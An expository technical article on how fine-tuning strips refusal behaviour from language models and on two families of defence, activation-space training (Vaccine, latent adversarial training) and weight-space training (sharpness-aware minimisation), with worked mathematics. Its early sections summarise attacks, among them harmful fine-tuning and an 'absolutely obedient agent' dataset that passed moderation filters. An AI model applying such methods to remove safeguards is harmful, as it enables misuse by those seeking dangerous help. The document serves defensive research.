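# Perturbing Activations or Perturbing Weights: Two Ways to Train Safety Behavior That Survives Fine-Tuning

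## How later fine-tuning removes safety behavior, and two ways to train against it

Developers train large language models in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text, and later stages, called alignment, teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which people routinely use to adapt a general model to a particular job. It can also remove the model's refusals quickly and cheaply, sometimes unintentionally.

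Two families of defense disturb the model during safety training so that it learns to stay safe when something disturbs it later. One family disturbs the hidden states, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. The other disturbs the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Whether these similar-looking methods give the same protection depends on what fine-tuning does to a model.

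### The 2023 experiments

Later work on the problem keeps returning to the experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid interface, and on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they could download. To test safety, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

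Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for five passes over ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Five training steps on the same examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100 examples, the rates reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 and 80.0% for Llama-2. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests beyond those they were trained on.

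A second attack used ten conversations with no harmful content, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The conversations trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its replies by agreeing. Harmfulness rates rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama-2.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5's starting rate differs from the one above because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) The Llama-2 run used the officially recommended settings; larger learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the loss of safety. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its alignment, or that training for helpfulness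 may conflict with harmlessness, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defenses, and searched over 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and little loss of general ability. Larger models do not seem to be more resistant. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack.

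### Three situations a defense may face

**Harmless fine-tuning** can remove some of a model's refusals as a side effect, for example when a company adapts the model to its own documents. No adversary is searching for the training run that does the most harm, so a defense only needs to survive typical runs. This is the mildest of the three cases, and the one where the loss is most likely to go unnoticed.

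**A poisoned dataset** is the threat to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The provider keeps the weights and runs the training; the customer only uploads data. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the uploaded data as a mixture,

$$D_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,D_{\text{benign}} + p\,D_{\text{harmful}},$$

where the harmful fraction $p$ is unknown to the provider. The attacker wants a model that still does its stated task well, since good performance on the task hides the damage. The provider does have other tools. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate came out at 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Filtering the data helps less than one might hope, because the "obedient agent" conversations passed every filter they tried, including the GPT-4 judge that had caught all 100 of the openly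 harmful examples.

Much of the research on defenses assumes a fine-tuning service of this kind, but OpenAI is closing its own. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had not used it before, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

Anyone who downloads a model with **open weights** can choose the fine-tuning data, training algorithm, learning rate and number of steps, change every weight, and try again after a failure. The developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some developers now run the attack themselves before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes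 fine-tuning the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst case.

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can intervene before, during or after it, but a developer that releases open weights can intervene only before release. Methods used at that stage are called alignment-stage defenses, and they include both families of perturbation training. Their designers can't see the later fine-tuning data and, with open weights, can't control how the later training runs. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a realistic aim is to make the attack onerous. That seems the right standard for these methods, although some of their names suggest a higher one.

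### Weights, hidden states and two losses

A language model consists of layers, each with its own weights. The first layer turns each piece of the prompt into a vector, and each later layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, until the last layer yields probabilities for the next word. The vector that layer $l$ computes is its hidden state, or activation, $h_l$. Hidden states change with the prompt, while the weights, together written $\theta$, stay the same.

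Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ that number, the loss, is

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. A training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning is many such steps, and the difference between the final and the initial weights is the displacement.

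Full-parameter fine-tuning can move the weights in any direction. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the correction at rank 8 is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that researchers built most alignment-stage defenses with such constrained updates in mind, and reports that those it tested fall short against full-parameter attacks. Harmful LoRA training was still nearly as effective as harmful full-parameter training in *TamperBench*, with harmfulness scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively, averaged over the models.

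The safety loss is the loss on a safe answer to a harmful prompt, usually a refusal, and it is low when the model refuses. The harmful loss is the loss on an answer that complies, and an attacker lowers it. When one loss falls, the other tends to rise, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Both can be high at once, though, as when the model replies with gibberish.

Defenses therefore differ in which loss they work on, and a "flat" loss landscape can mean different things in different papers. *Antibody* (2026) describes searching for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, so that an attacker's training makes little progress, and choosing the ones with the lowest safety loss. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* instead trains the model so that its safety loss stays low after a simulated attack changes the weights.

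### What the tests measure

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a strict version that counts only answers given the worst score. *TamperBench* uses StrongREJECT, an automatic score between 0 and 1 that reflects whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

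A model can fail to refuse a request and still produce nothing harmful, so refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines, doesn't measure how often its output is harmful. In the experiment by Akram and colleagues, the defense with the least harmful output was not the one with the most refusals. That test used ten prompts and a single run per configuration, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about the defenses themselves.

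Unlearning tries to delete dangerous knowledge instead of teaching refusal, so it needs a different measure. Researchers test the model on questions about the deleted subject, fine-tune it in what they call a relearning attack, and test it again. The accuracy it regains shows how much of the knowledge was still recoverable.

All of these can mislead without a check on general ability. Hossain and colleagues found that when they searched only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning could lower Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be of little use to anyone making them. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Defenses need the same check, because a model that has lost its abilities is also hard to misuse.

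### Min-max training

Both families of defense build on adversarial training, which researchers first developed to protect classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. It fits in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \delta).$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \delta)$ is the average safety loss of a model with weights $\theta$ under a perturbation $\delta$. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of length at most $\rho$ that raises the safety loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two.

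Finding the true worst case is too expensive for a model with billions of weights, so most methods approximate it with a single gradient. For a small $\delta$ the loss rises by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever $\delta$ disturbs. For a given length, that product is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$, which gives

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

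and a rise of about $\rho\|g\|$. With $g = (3, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the perturbation is $(0.06, 0.08)$ and the loss goes up by about 0.5. The approximation is good for small $\rho$ and gets worse as $\rho$ grows.

The $\delta$ in the formula can be added to either activations or weights. Activation-space training replaces a layer's activations $h_l$ with $h_l + \delta_l$ during the forward pass, and the remaining layers compute from the result. Each prompt gets its own perturbation. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) introduced this approach to alignment as a defense against harmful fine-tuning, and latent adversarial training also perturbs activations. Weight-space training runs the model with $\theta + \delta$ in place of $\theta$, so all the prompts in a batch share one perturbation. The standard example is sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced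 in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to make models generalize better. Other weight-space methods use random noise, or a displacement copied from a simulated attack, instead of a worst-case perturbation.

An actual attack always changes the weights, and hidden states shift only as a result. A defense that perturbs hidden states therefore relies on its training perturbations resembling the shifts that fine-tuning will cause. Weight-space training avoids this assumption by perturbing the weights directly, but it still assumes a limit on the size of the change. Successful min-max training protects against perturbations up to length $\rho$, and someone who holds the weights can keep fine-tuning until the change exceeds any $\rho$ the developer chose.

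### How far and how fast

Two quantities decide whether an attack succeeds: how far the weights can move before safety fails, and how quickly an attacker can move them. For plain gradient descent on harmful data a simple inequality connects them. After $T$ steps the displacement satisfies

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t)\|.$$

Suppose the model stays safe under every change to its weights smaller than $r$, and the norm of the harmful loss's gradient never exceeds $G$ during fine-tuning. Then an attacker using learning rate $\eta$ needs at least $r/(\eta G)$ steps to make the model unsafe. A defender can try to increase $r$ or reduce $G$, but the attacker chooses $\eta$ if the weights are open.

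How far the weights can move before safety fails depends heavily on the direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that safety survives sizeable random changes to the weights, within what others call a safety basin, but that a very short move in the worst direction destroys it. Fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and harmful fine-tuning is much closer to the worst case. The radius $r$ within which safety survives in every direction may therefore be tiny, even for a model that looks robust to noise.

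There is a theoretical limit to how well defenses can slow an attacker's fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that, for a broad class of defenses that slow the convergence of training, an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast convergence by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly. In practice, Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at best, although developers of defenses often report thousands or more. They note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

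## How weight changes and activation changes translate into each other

Fine-tuning changes hidden states only by changing the weights, so the value of training against shifted hidden states depends on how changes in one translate into changes in the other. A few lines of algebra give the exact relationship for a single linear layer, but for a whole language model there are only approximations and special cases.

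### One linear layer

Let $x$ now stand for the vector that enters a layer, instead of the prompt, and let the layer compute $Wx$, where $W$ is its weight matrix. Adding a matrix $D$ to the weights gives

$$(W + D)x = Wx + Dx,$$

so the output shifts by $Dx$. The length of that shift is at most $\|D\|\,|x|$, where $\|D\|$ is the most by which $D$ can stretch a vector of length one.

To go the other way, pick one input $x$ and a shift $d$ that its output should undergo. The matrix

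$$D = \frac{d\,x^{\top}}{|x|^2}$$

produces it, because $x^{\top}x = |x|^2$ and therefore $Dx = d$. Its norm is $|d|/|x|$. No matrix with a smaller norm will do, since $|d| = |Dx| \le \|D\|\,|x|$. The longer the input vector, the smaller the weight change that a given shift requires.

Take $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $d = (1, 0)$. Then

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.16 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

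with norm 0.2. Multiplying it by $(3,4)$ gives $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ in the first coordinate, as intended. The same matrix leaves the input $(4, -3)$ unmoved, because $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, and it shifts $(6, 8)$ by $(2, 0)$, twice as much as $(3,4)$. In general it shifts an input $u$ by $d$ times $(x \cdot u)/|x|^2$, so the effect on other inputs depends on how far they point in the same direction as $x$.

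In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive this formula inside a transformer block to explain how a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Extra text in the prompt changes the vector that the attention layer passes to the next weight matrix. They prove that changing that matrix instead would have the same effect, and that the smallest such change is the matrix above, which has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $x$. The equivalence is exact, but each token needs its own weight change.

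### From one layer to a network

If training has made a model safe under every shift of norm up to $r$ in one layer's output, the model is also safe under every change to that layer's weights of norm up to $r/|x|$, where $x$ is the layer's input. Such a change shifts the output by at most $r$. For example, with $r = 1$ and $|x| = 5$, the limit on the weight change is 0.2. When inputs have different norms, the limit is $r$ divided by the largest norm.

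The limit applies to how far $D$ can stretch any single vector, so a change that is large in total can still meet it if the change spreads evenly over many directions. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have entries whose squares sum to $12.8^2$ and still stretch no vector by more than a factor of 0.2.

Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, though. Changes in earlier layers shift the protected layer's hidden state, and the guarantee holds as long as their combined shift stays below $r$. But small changes compound across layers. In a network of 32 linear layers that each preserve length, raising every weight by 1% makes the final output $1.01^{32} \approx 1.37$ times as long, a shift of 37%, while the same change to one layer would cause a shift of 1%. The guarantee does not cover changes in layers after the protected one, because they alter what the model does with the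 hidden state. Protecting a very late layer does not solve this, because few layers remain to correct a disturbance before it reaches the answer.

Real layers are also nonlinear. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the correspondence for the gated multilayer perceptron, a component of most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It computes

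$$W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small shift $\Delta h$ in the incoming hidden state enters the formula as $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. Small weight changes enter at the same two places, as $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$. But a change to the last matrix, $W_d$, adds a term that has no counterpart among shifts of the incoming hidden state. A shift added after the component can reproduce that term. The place where a defense disturbs the hidden states therefore matters, and on this analysis it should come late in the block. Both expansions leave out second-order terms, so the correspondence may fail for large changes.

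Adila and colleagues also trained activation shifts as a replacement for fine-tuning. They added a learned shift after each block, computed from the hidden state, and left the original weights unchanged. Averaged across tasks and models, accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full-parameter fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Shifts at every layer therefore seem able to reproduce most of what ordinary fine-tuning does for a task. This is somewhat encouraging for activation-space defenses, but the experiment shows only that suitable shifts exist. A defense helps only if its training perturbations resemble those shifts and are large enough.

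Length may be the harder requirement when a defense disturbs a single layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. In two selected pairings of model and task, they replaced the hidden state at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it performs the target task. This had less than 2% of the effect of making the replacement through all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that did work at one layer were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. They did not test fine-tuning, but if it behaves similarly, a shift at one layer that matches the effect of changes in many layers could be much longer than any radius a defender would train on.

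### One change for all inputs, or one for each

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, compare the shared weight change of ordinary weight-space training with a separate one for each example, which is closer to what activation-space training does:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[L_i(\theta+\epsilon)-L_i(\theta)\big] \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\epsilon_i\|\le\rho}\big[L_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L_i(\theta)\big].$$

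Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The right-hand side is at least as large because each example gets the perturbation that raises its own loss most, while on the left-hand side all examples share one perturbation. Per-example perturbations take $2N$ forward and $2N$ backward passes for a batch of $N$ examples, compared with two of each for a shared perturbation. Activation-space training avoids most of this extra computation because a single backward pass yields a separate gradient for every example's hidden states.

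At a single linear layer, the two families differ only in that all inputs share the same weight change. If each input vector $x$ could have its own weight change of norm up to $\rho$, weight-space training would be the same as activation-space training with radius $\rho|x|$, because by the formula for $D$, the possible shifts of each input would be exactly the vectors of length up to $\rho|x|$.

Sharing one weight change across inputs matters most when similar inputs have to move in different directions. Suppose $(3, 4)$ should shift by $(1, 0)$ and the nearby input $(3, 4.1)$ by $(-1, 0)$. In activation space, each shift has norm 1. The only weight change that produces both shifts has first row $(27, -20)$ and a norm of about 33.6, 168 times the norm needed for the first shift alone. Activation-space training therefore prepares a model for combinations of shifts that no small fine-tuning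 run could cause, which may waste some of the model's capacity. Weight-space training leaves those combinations out. This doesn't weaken the defense against fine-tuning, but it leaves the model less protected against attackers who craft a new input each time.

Someone who wants a model to comply with every harmful request doesn't need opposite shifts, however. If the hidden states of harmful requests have a direction in common, one small weight change can push them all the same way, as $D$ does with $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, and barely touch inputs that lack that direction. A shift that is the same for every input is easier still. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts fine-tuning and steering into one formula,

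$$(W + \Delta W)h + (b + \Delta b),$$

in which steering with a fixed vector changes only the bias $b$, a constant that some layers add to their output. So the requirement that all inputs share one change probably does little to hold back this kind of attacker.

### The duality argument

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, start from the same algebra. Adversarial training adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a layer's input, so the output becomes $Wx + W\delta$. Sharpness-aware minimization adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the weights, so the output becomes $Wx + \delta x$. Both add a vector to $Wx$, so a model whose later layers tolerate one should also tolerate the other to some extent. They offer this only as intuition, and the argument is incomplete because the two sets of added vectors can differ in size and direction.

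They then prove a version of the claim for a linear classifier with two kinds of input features. One feature agrees with the correct label with probability $p$, and no small perturbation can flip its sign. The others each carry a weak signal of size $\eta$, which a small perturbation can reverse. A more robust classifier puts more of its weight on the first feature. Adversarial training with perturbations up to $\epsilon$ multiplies that feature's relative weight by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, and sharpness-aware training multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$ the factors are 2 and 1.0017. Both methods push in the same direction, but weight perturbations need to be far larger to have the same effect. (Equal values of $\epsilon$ do not make for an equal contest, since one limits a change to inputs and the other a change to weights.)

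Tests on image classifiers gave a similar ordering. Under small adversarial changes to the images, accuracy was 3.4% after standard training, 25.4% after sharpness-aware training, and 52.4% or 57.5% after two versions of adversarial training. On unmodified images, sharpness-aware training had the best accuracy at 78.7%, compared with 76.0% for standard training and at most 64.2% for adversarial training. Perturbing weights during training therefore gave some robustness to changed inputs, but adversarial training gave more than twice the accuracy on the altered images. An activation-space defense depends on transfer in the other direction, from hidden states to weights, which this experiment does not measure.

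Some indirect evidence for that direction comes from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), which compared image models that had all gone through some form of adversarial training on inputs. The more robust models tended to lie in flatter regions of weight space, meaning that their loss on adversarial images changed less when their weights were perturbed. This is only modest support, because the result is a correlation among image classifiers, and a common cause such as early stopping could produce both robustness and flatness.

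Perturbing weights during training can also act like a penalty on large hidden states. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) analyze a two-layer linear network with output $f = v \cdot z$, where $z = Wx$ is the hidden state and $v$ holds the last layer's weights. They isolate how sharpness-aware minimization changes the gradient of $f$ when it perturbs the weights separately for each example. This change is approximately equivalent to adding two penalties to ordinary training, one on the length of $z$ and one on the length of $v$.

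This is unsurprising given the one-layer formula. A change $\epsilon$ to the last layer's weights moves the output by $\epsilon \cdot z$, so shrinking $z$ makes the output less sensitive to such changes. Changes to $W$ reach the output through $v$, which is why the second penalty falls on $v$. Both $z$ and $v$ also became shorter when Baek and colleagues trained ResNet18, a deep image network, with sharpness-aware minimization. Adding the two penalties to standard training recovered a large part, but not all, of the method's benefit. Their experiments concerned mislabeled training data and are not evidence about refusals, but they do show that perturbing weights can act on hidden states, at least partly by making them shorter.

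### Swapping tokens at the embedding layer

A change of text corresponds neatly to a change of weights only in a language model's first layer, the embedding layer. This layer stores one vector for each token, the word or word fragment that the model reads as a unit. If a token is written as a vector $e$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, its stored vector is $We$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. Replacing the token $e$ with $e'$ shifts the layer's output by $d = We' - We$. Since $|e| = 1$, the weight change $D = d\,e^{\top}$ has the same effect. It replaces the stored vector for $e$ with the one for $e'$ and leaves the others unchanged.

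Chen and colleagues use this correspondence to extend their bound on fine-tuning damage to changes in the prompt. Let $p$ be the model's average safety score, between 0 and 1, when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs its weights. After $k$ token substitutions, the average score is approximately at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|We_i - We_i'\|^2}\right),$$

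where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A model that tolerates more noise in its weights can tolerate larger substitutions.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues establish a score of at least 0.9 at $\sigma = 0.003$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the bound stays above 0.5, their threshold for a safe answer, only while the substitutions' combined distance is below about 0.004. Substitutions that small tend to be trivial, such as adding or removing a word's leading space, and most others have too large an effect for the theorem to be useful. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and restrict it to the first layer. It does not cover attacks that change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalization.

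### Relative flatness

The matrix $D = d\,x^{\top}/|x|^2$ reproduces a chosen shift for one input. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use an identity that holds for every input at once:

$$W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x.$$

Replacing the features $x$ with $x + Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix, has the same effect as adding $WA$ to the weights $W$. This holds exactly for perturbations of any size, but only if the shift $Ax$ is the same linear function of every input. For any single nonzero input and any desired shift, some $A$ produces that shift. An activation-space adversary in effect picks a new $A$ for each prompt, so the identity does not make the two kinds of training equivalent.

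It does offer a better way to measure flatness. Ordinary sharpness has a flaw that we can see from the one-layer formula. In many networks, doubling one layer's output and halving the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged. But the second layer's input vector is now twice as long, so a weight change half as large produces the same shift. In the earlier example, the input becomes $(6, 8)$ and the norm of $D$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The minimum looks sharper in that layer even though the model behaves the same.

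Petzka and colleagues correct for this by taking the size of the weights into account. Their measure, relative flatness, is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} (w_s \cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of the weight matrix, $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. Halving the weights divides the products of rows by four and multiplies the second derivatives by four, so $\kappa$ stays the same. Its main use has been to predict and improve performance on new data: *FAM* (2023) turns it into a penalty during training.

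At a minimum of the loss, Petzka and colleagues show that $\kappa$ controls the damage from small changes to the features. If $A$ is a random rotation or reflection scaled by $\delta$, and there are $m$ features, the loss rises on average by at most

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa + O(\delta^3).$$

This is the clearest available link between flatness in weight space and robustness in activation space, but it has conditions that matter for safety. It averages over random perturbations, while an attacker looks for ones that cause failures. It also assumes that small changes to the features don't change the correct label. That seems reasonable for a plainly harmful request, which the model should still refuse. It is less reasonable near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, where a question about killing a computer process may have a hidden state close to that of a question about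 killing a person. In a synthetic test where this assumption didn't hold, flatness no longer correlated with how well the model did on new data.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found further limits in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which extended the theory to adversarial changes in a model's input and tested it on image classifiers. Flatter models had a larger radius within which the loss hardly rises, but in the paper's bound that radius levels off even as the measured sharpness goes to zero. In the experiments, the loss stayed nearly constant early in an attack and then rose abruptly, and the safe region was too small to stop the attack from changing the predicted label.

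The reason lies partly in what the measure picks up. For the last layer, they derive a simplified version of it for a single example:

$$\|W\|^2\,|x|^2 \sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. With two classes at 50% each, the sum is 0.5. At 99% and 1% it is about 0.02, or 25 times smaller, so a confident model looks flat whether or not it is right. Along an attack, sharpness peaked where the predicted label changed and then fell almost to zero as the model became confident in the wrong answer. A model that refuses with great confidence could look flat in the same way, and so could one that an attacker has trained to comply with equal confidence.

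Walter and colleagues measure curvature only near the last layer because they show that, in networks built from simpler layers, all curvature originates there. They note in a footnote that this does not hold for transformers, because attention can introduce its own curvature. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so a flat last layer does not imply that the weights in earlier layers, which fine-tuning also changes, lie in a flat region.

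## Training against perturbed hidden states

### The drift that Vaccine targets

Vaccine began with a measurement of how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmful examples and SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. They ran the safety-training prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved. They call this distance harmful embedding drift, using "embedding" to mean a hidden state. Both the drift and the loss on the safe answers grew with the share of harmful data in the mixture.

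They conclude that drift breaks the alignment. The timing fits, since drift began to climb at about step 1,000 of fine-tuning and the loss on safe answers rose after about step 1,500. But the one-layer formula shows that any change to a layer's weights shifts its output, so some drift would appear whether or not it caused the harm.

### How Vaccine trains

Vaccine adds artificial drift during safety training so that the model learns to give the safe answer despite drift, rather than trying to prevent drift. This is min-max training in which the perturbation has a separate part $\delta_l$ for the output of each layer $l$. The radius $\rho$ limits the combined size of these parts, so solving the inner problem also determines how the perturbation is divided among layers.

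If $g_l$ is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to layer $l$'s hidden state, the usual single-gradient approximation becomes

$$\delta_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k\|g_k\|^2}}.$$

With two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4, and $\rho=2$, the perturbations have norms 1.2 and 1.6. The layer to which the loss is more sensitive gets the larger perturbation. This solution assumes that the effects of perturbing each layer add up, and ignores that a shift at an early layer also changes every later hidden state.

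Each training step runs the network forward and backward twice. The first pass computes the gradients $g_l$, which determine the perturbations. The second pass runs the same batch with the perturbations added, and its gradient updates the weights. The finished model runs without perturbations. On an A100 graphics processor, a step for Llama-2-7B took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, with almost no extra memory. A provider needs to do this training only once, however many customers later fine-tune the model.

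When Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based perturbation with random noise, no amount of noise beat it on both harmful score and SST-2 accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful instructions that a moderation model flags as unsafe. One noise setting produced a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8%, while gradient-based perturbations with $\rho=2$ produced 49.0 and 93.6%.

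A larger radius protects the model more but reduces its ability somewhat. As $\rho$ rose from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after fine-tuning fell from 54.4 to 44.2, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. A larger radius also went with less flagged content in the small experiment by Akram and colleagues. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a badly chosen radius can make the defense fail or training unstable.

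In the radius experiment, raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 lowered the loss on the safe training answers after the attack from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. With the larger radius, the model better retained the answers it was trained to give but was no safer on new requests. Vaccine optimizes for low loss under perturbation, so this result is a reason to doubt that success at the training objective carries over to safety.

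### Vaccine's original results

In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B was trained on safe answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from SST-2, some of them replaced with harmful ones. Both stages used LoRA at rank 8. With 5% harmful data, the harmful score was 52.6 after ordinary safety training and 42.8 after Vaccine. With 20%, the scores were 60.0 and 56.6, so Vaccine's advantage shrank from 9.8 points to 3.4. SST-2 accuracy was usually one or two points lower with Vaccine.

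These models were not very safe even before user fine-tuning. The Vaccine-trained model started with a harmful score of 43.8, and an attack with 10% harmful data raised it only to 48.2. The experiments show that the defense preserves weak alignment somewhat better than ordinary training does, but they don't show how well it would work on a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

More fine-tuning data also wore the protection down. With the harmful share fixed at 5%, Vaccine's score went from 41.4 after fine-tuning on 500 examples to 55.4 after 2,500, while ordinary safety training went from 49.6 to 61.4. Vaccine lowered the score by 5.6 points on OPT-2.7B and 6.4 on Vicuna-7B. Across tasks on Llama-2-7B the gain ranged from 13.8 points with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, to 3.4 with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the fine-tuning used more examples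 and more passes. (The paper gives 10% as the default harmful share, but the Llama-2 scores in these comparisons match its 5% runs.)

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) has a different origin. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to fix failures that developers have not found. Inputs that trigger such failures are hard to find because there are so many possible inputs. They hypothesized that the failures may be easier to trigger by perturbing the hidden states, where a model represents text more abstractly. They say they are not defending against an attacker with access to hidden states.

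The model can be written as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns the prompt into hidden states at a chosen layer and $g$ turns those into an answer. LAT searches for a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\rho$ that makes $g(f(x)+\delta)$ give a wrong answer, then trains the weights so that it gives the right one. Vaccine finds its perturbation with one gradient step, while LAT uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and pulls $\delta$ back inside the radius whenever it strays outside. The extra steps bring $\delta$ closer to the worst case when the loss curves sharply, but each one requires another pass through the network.

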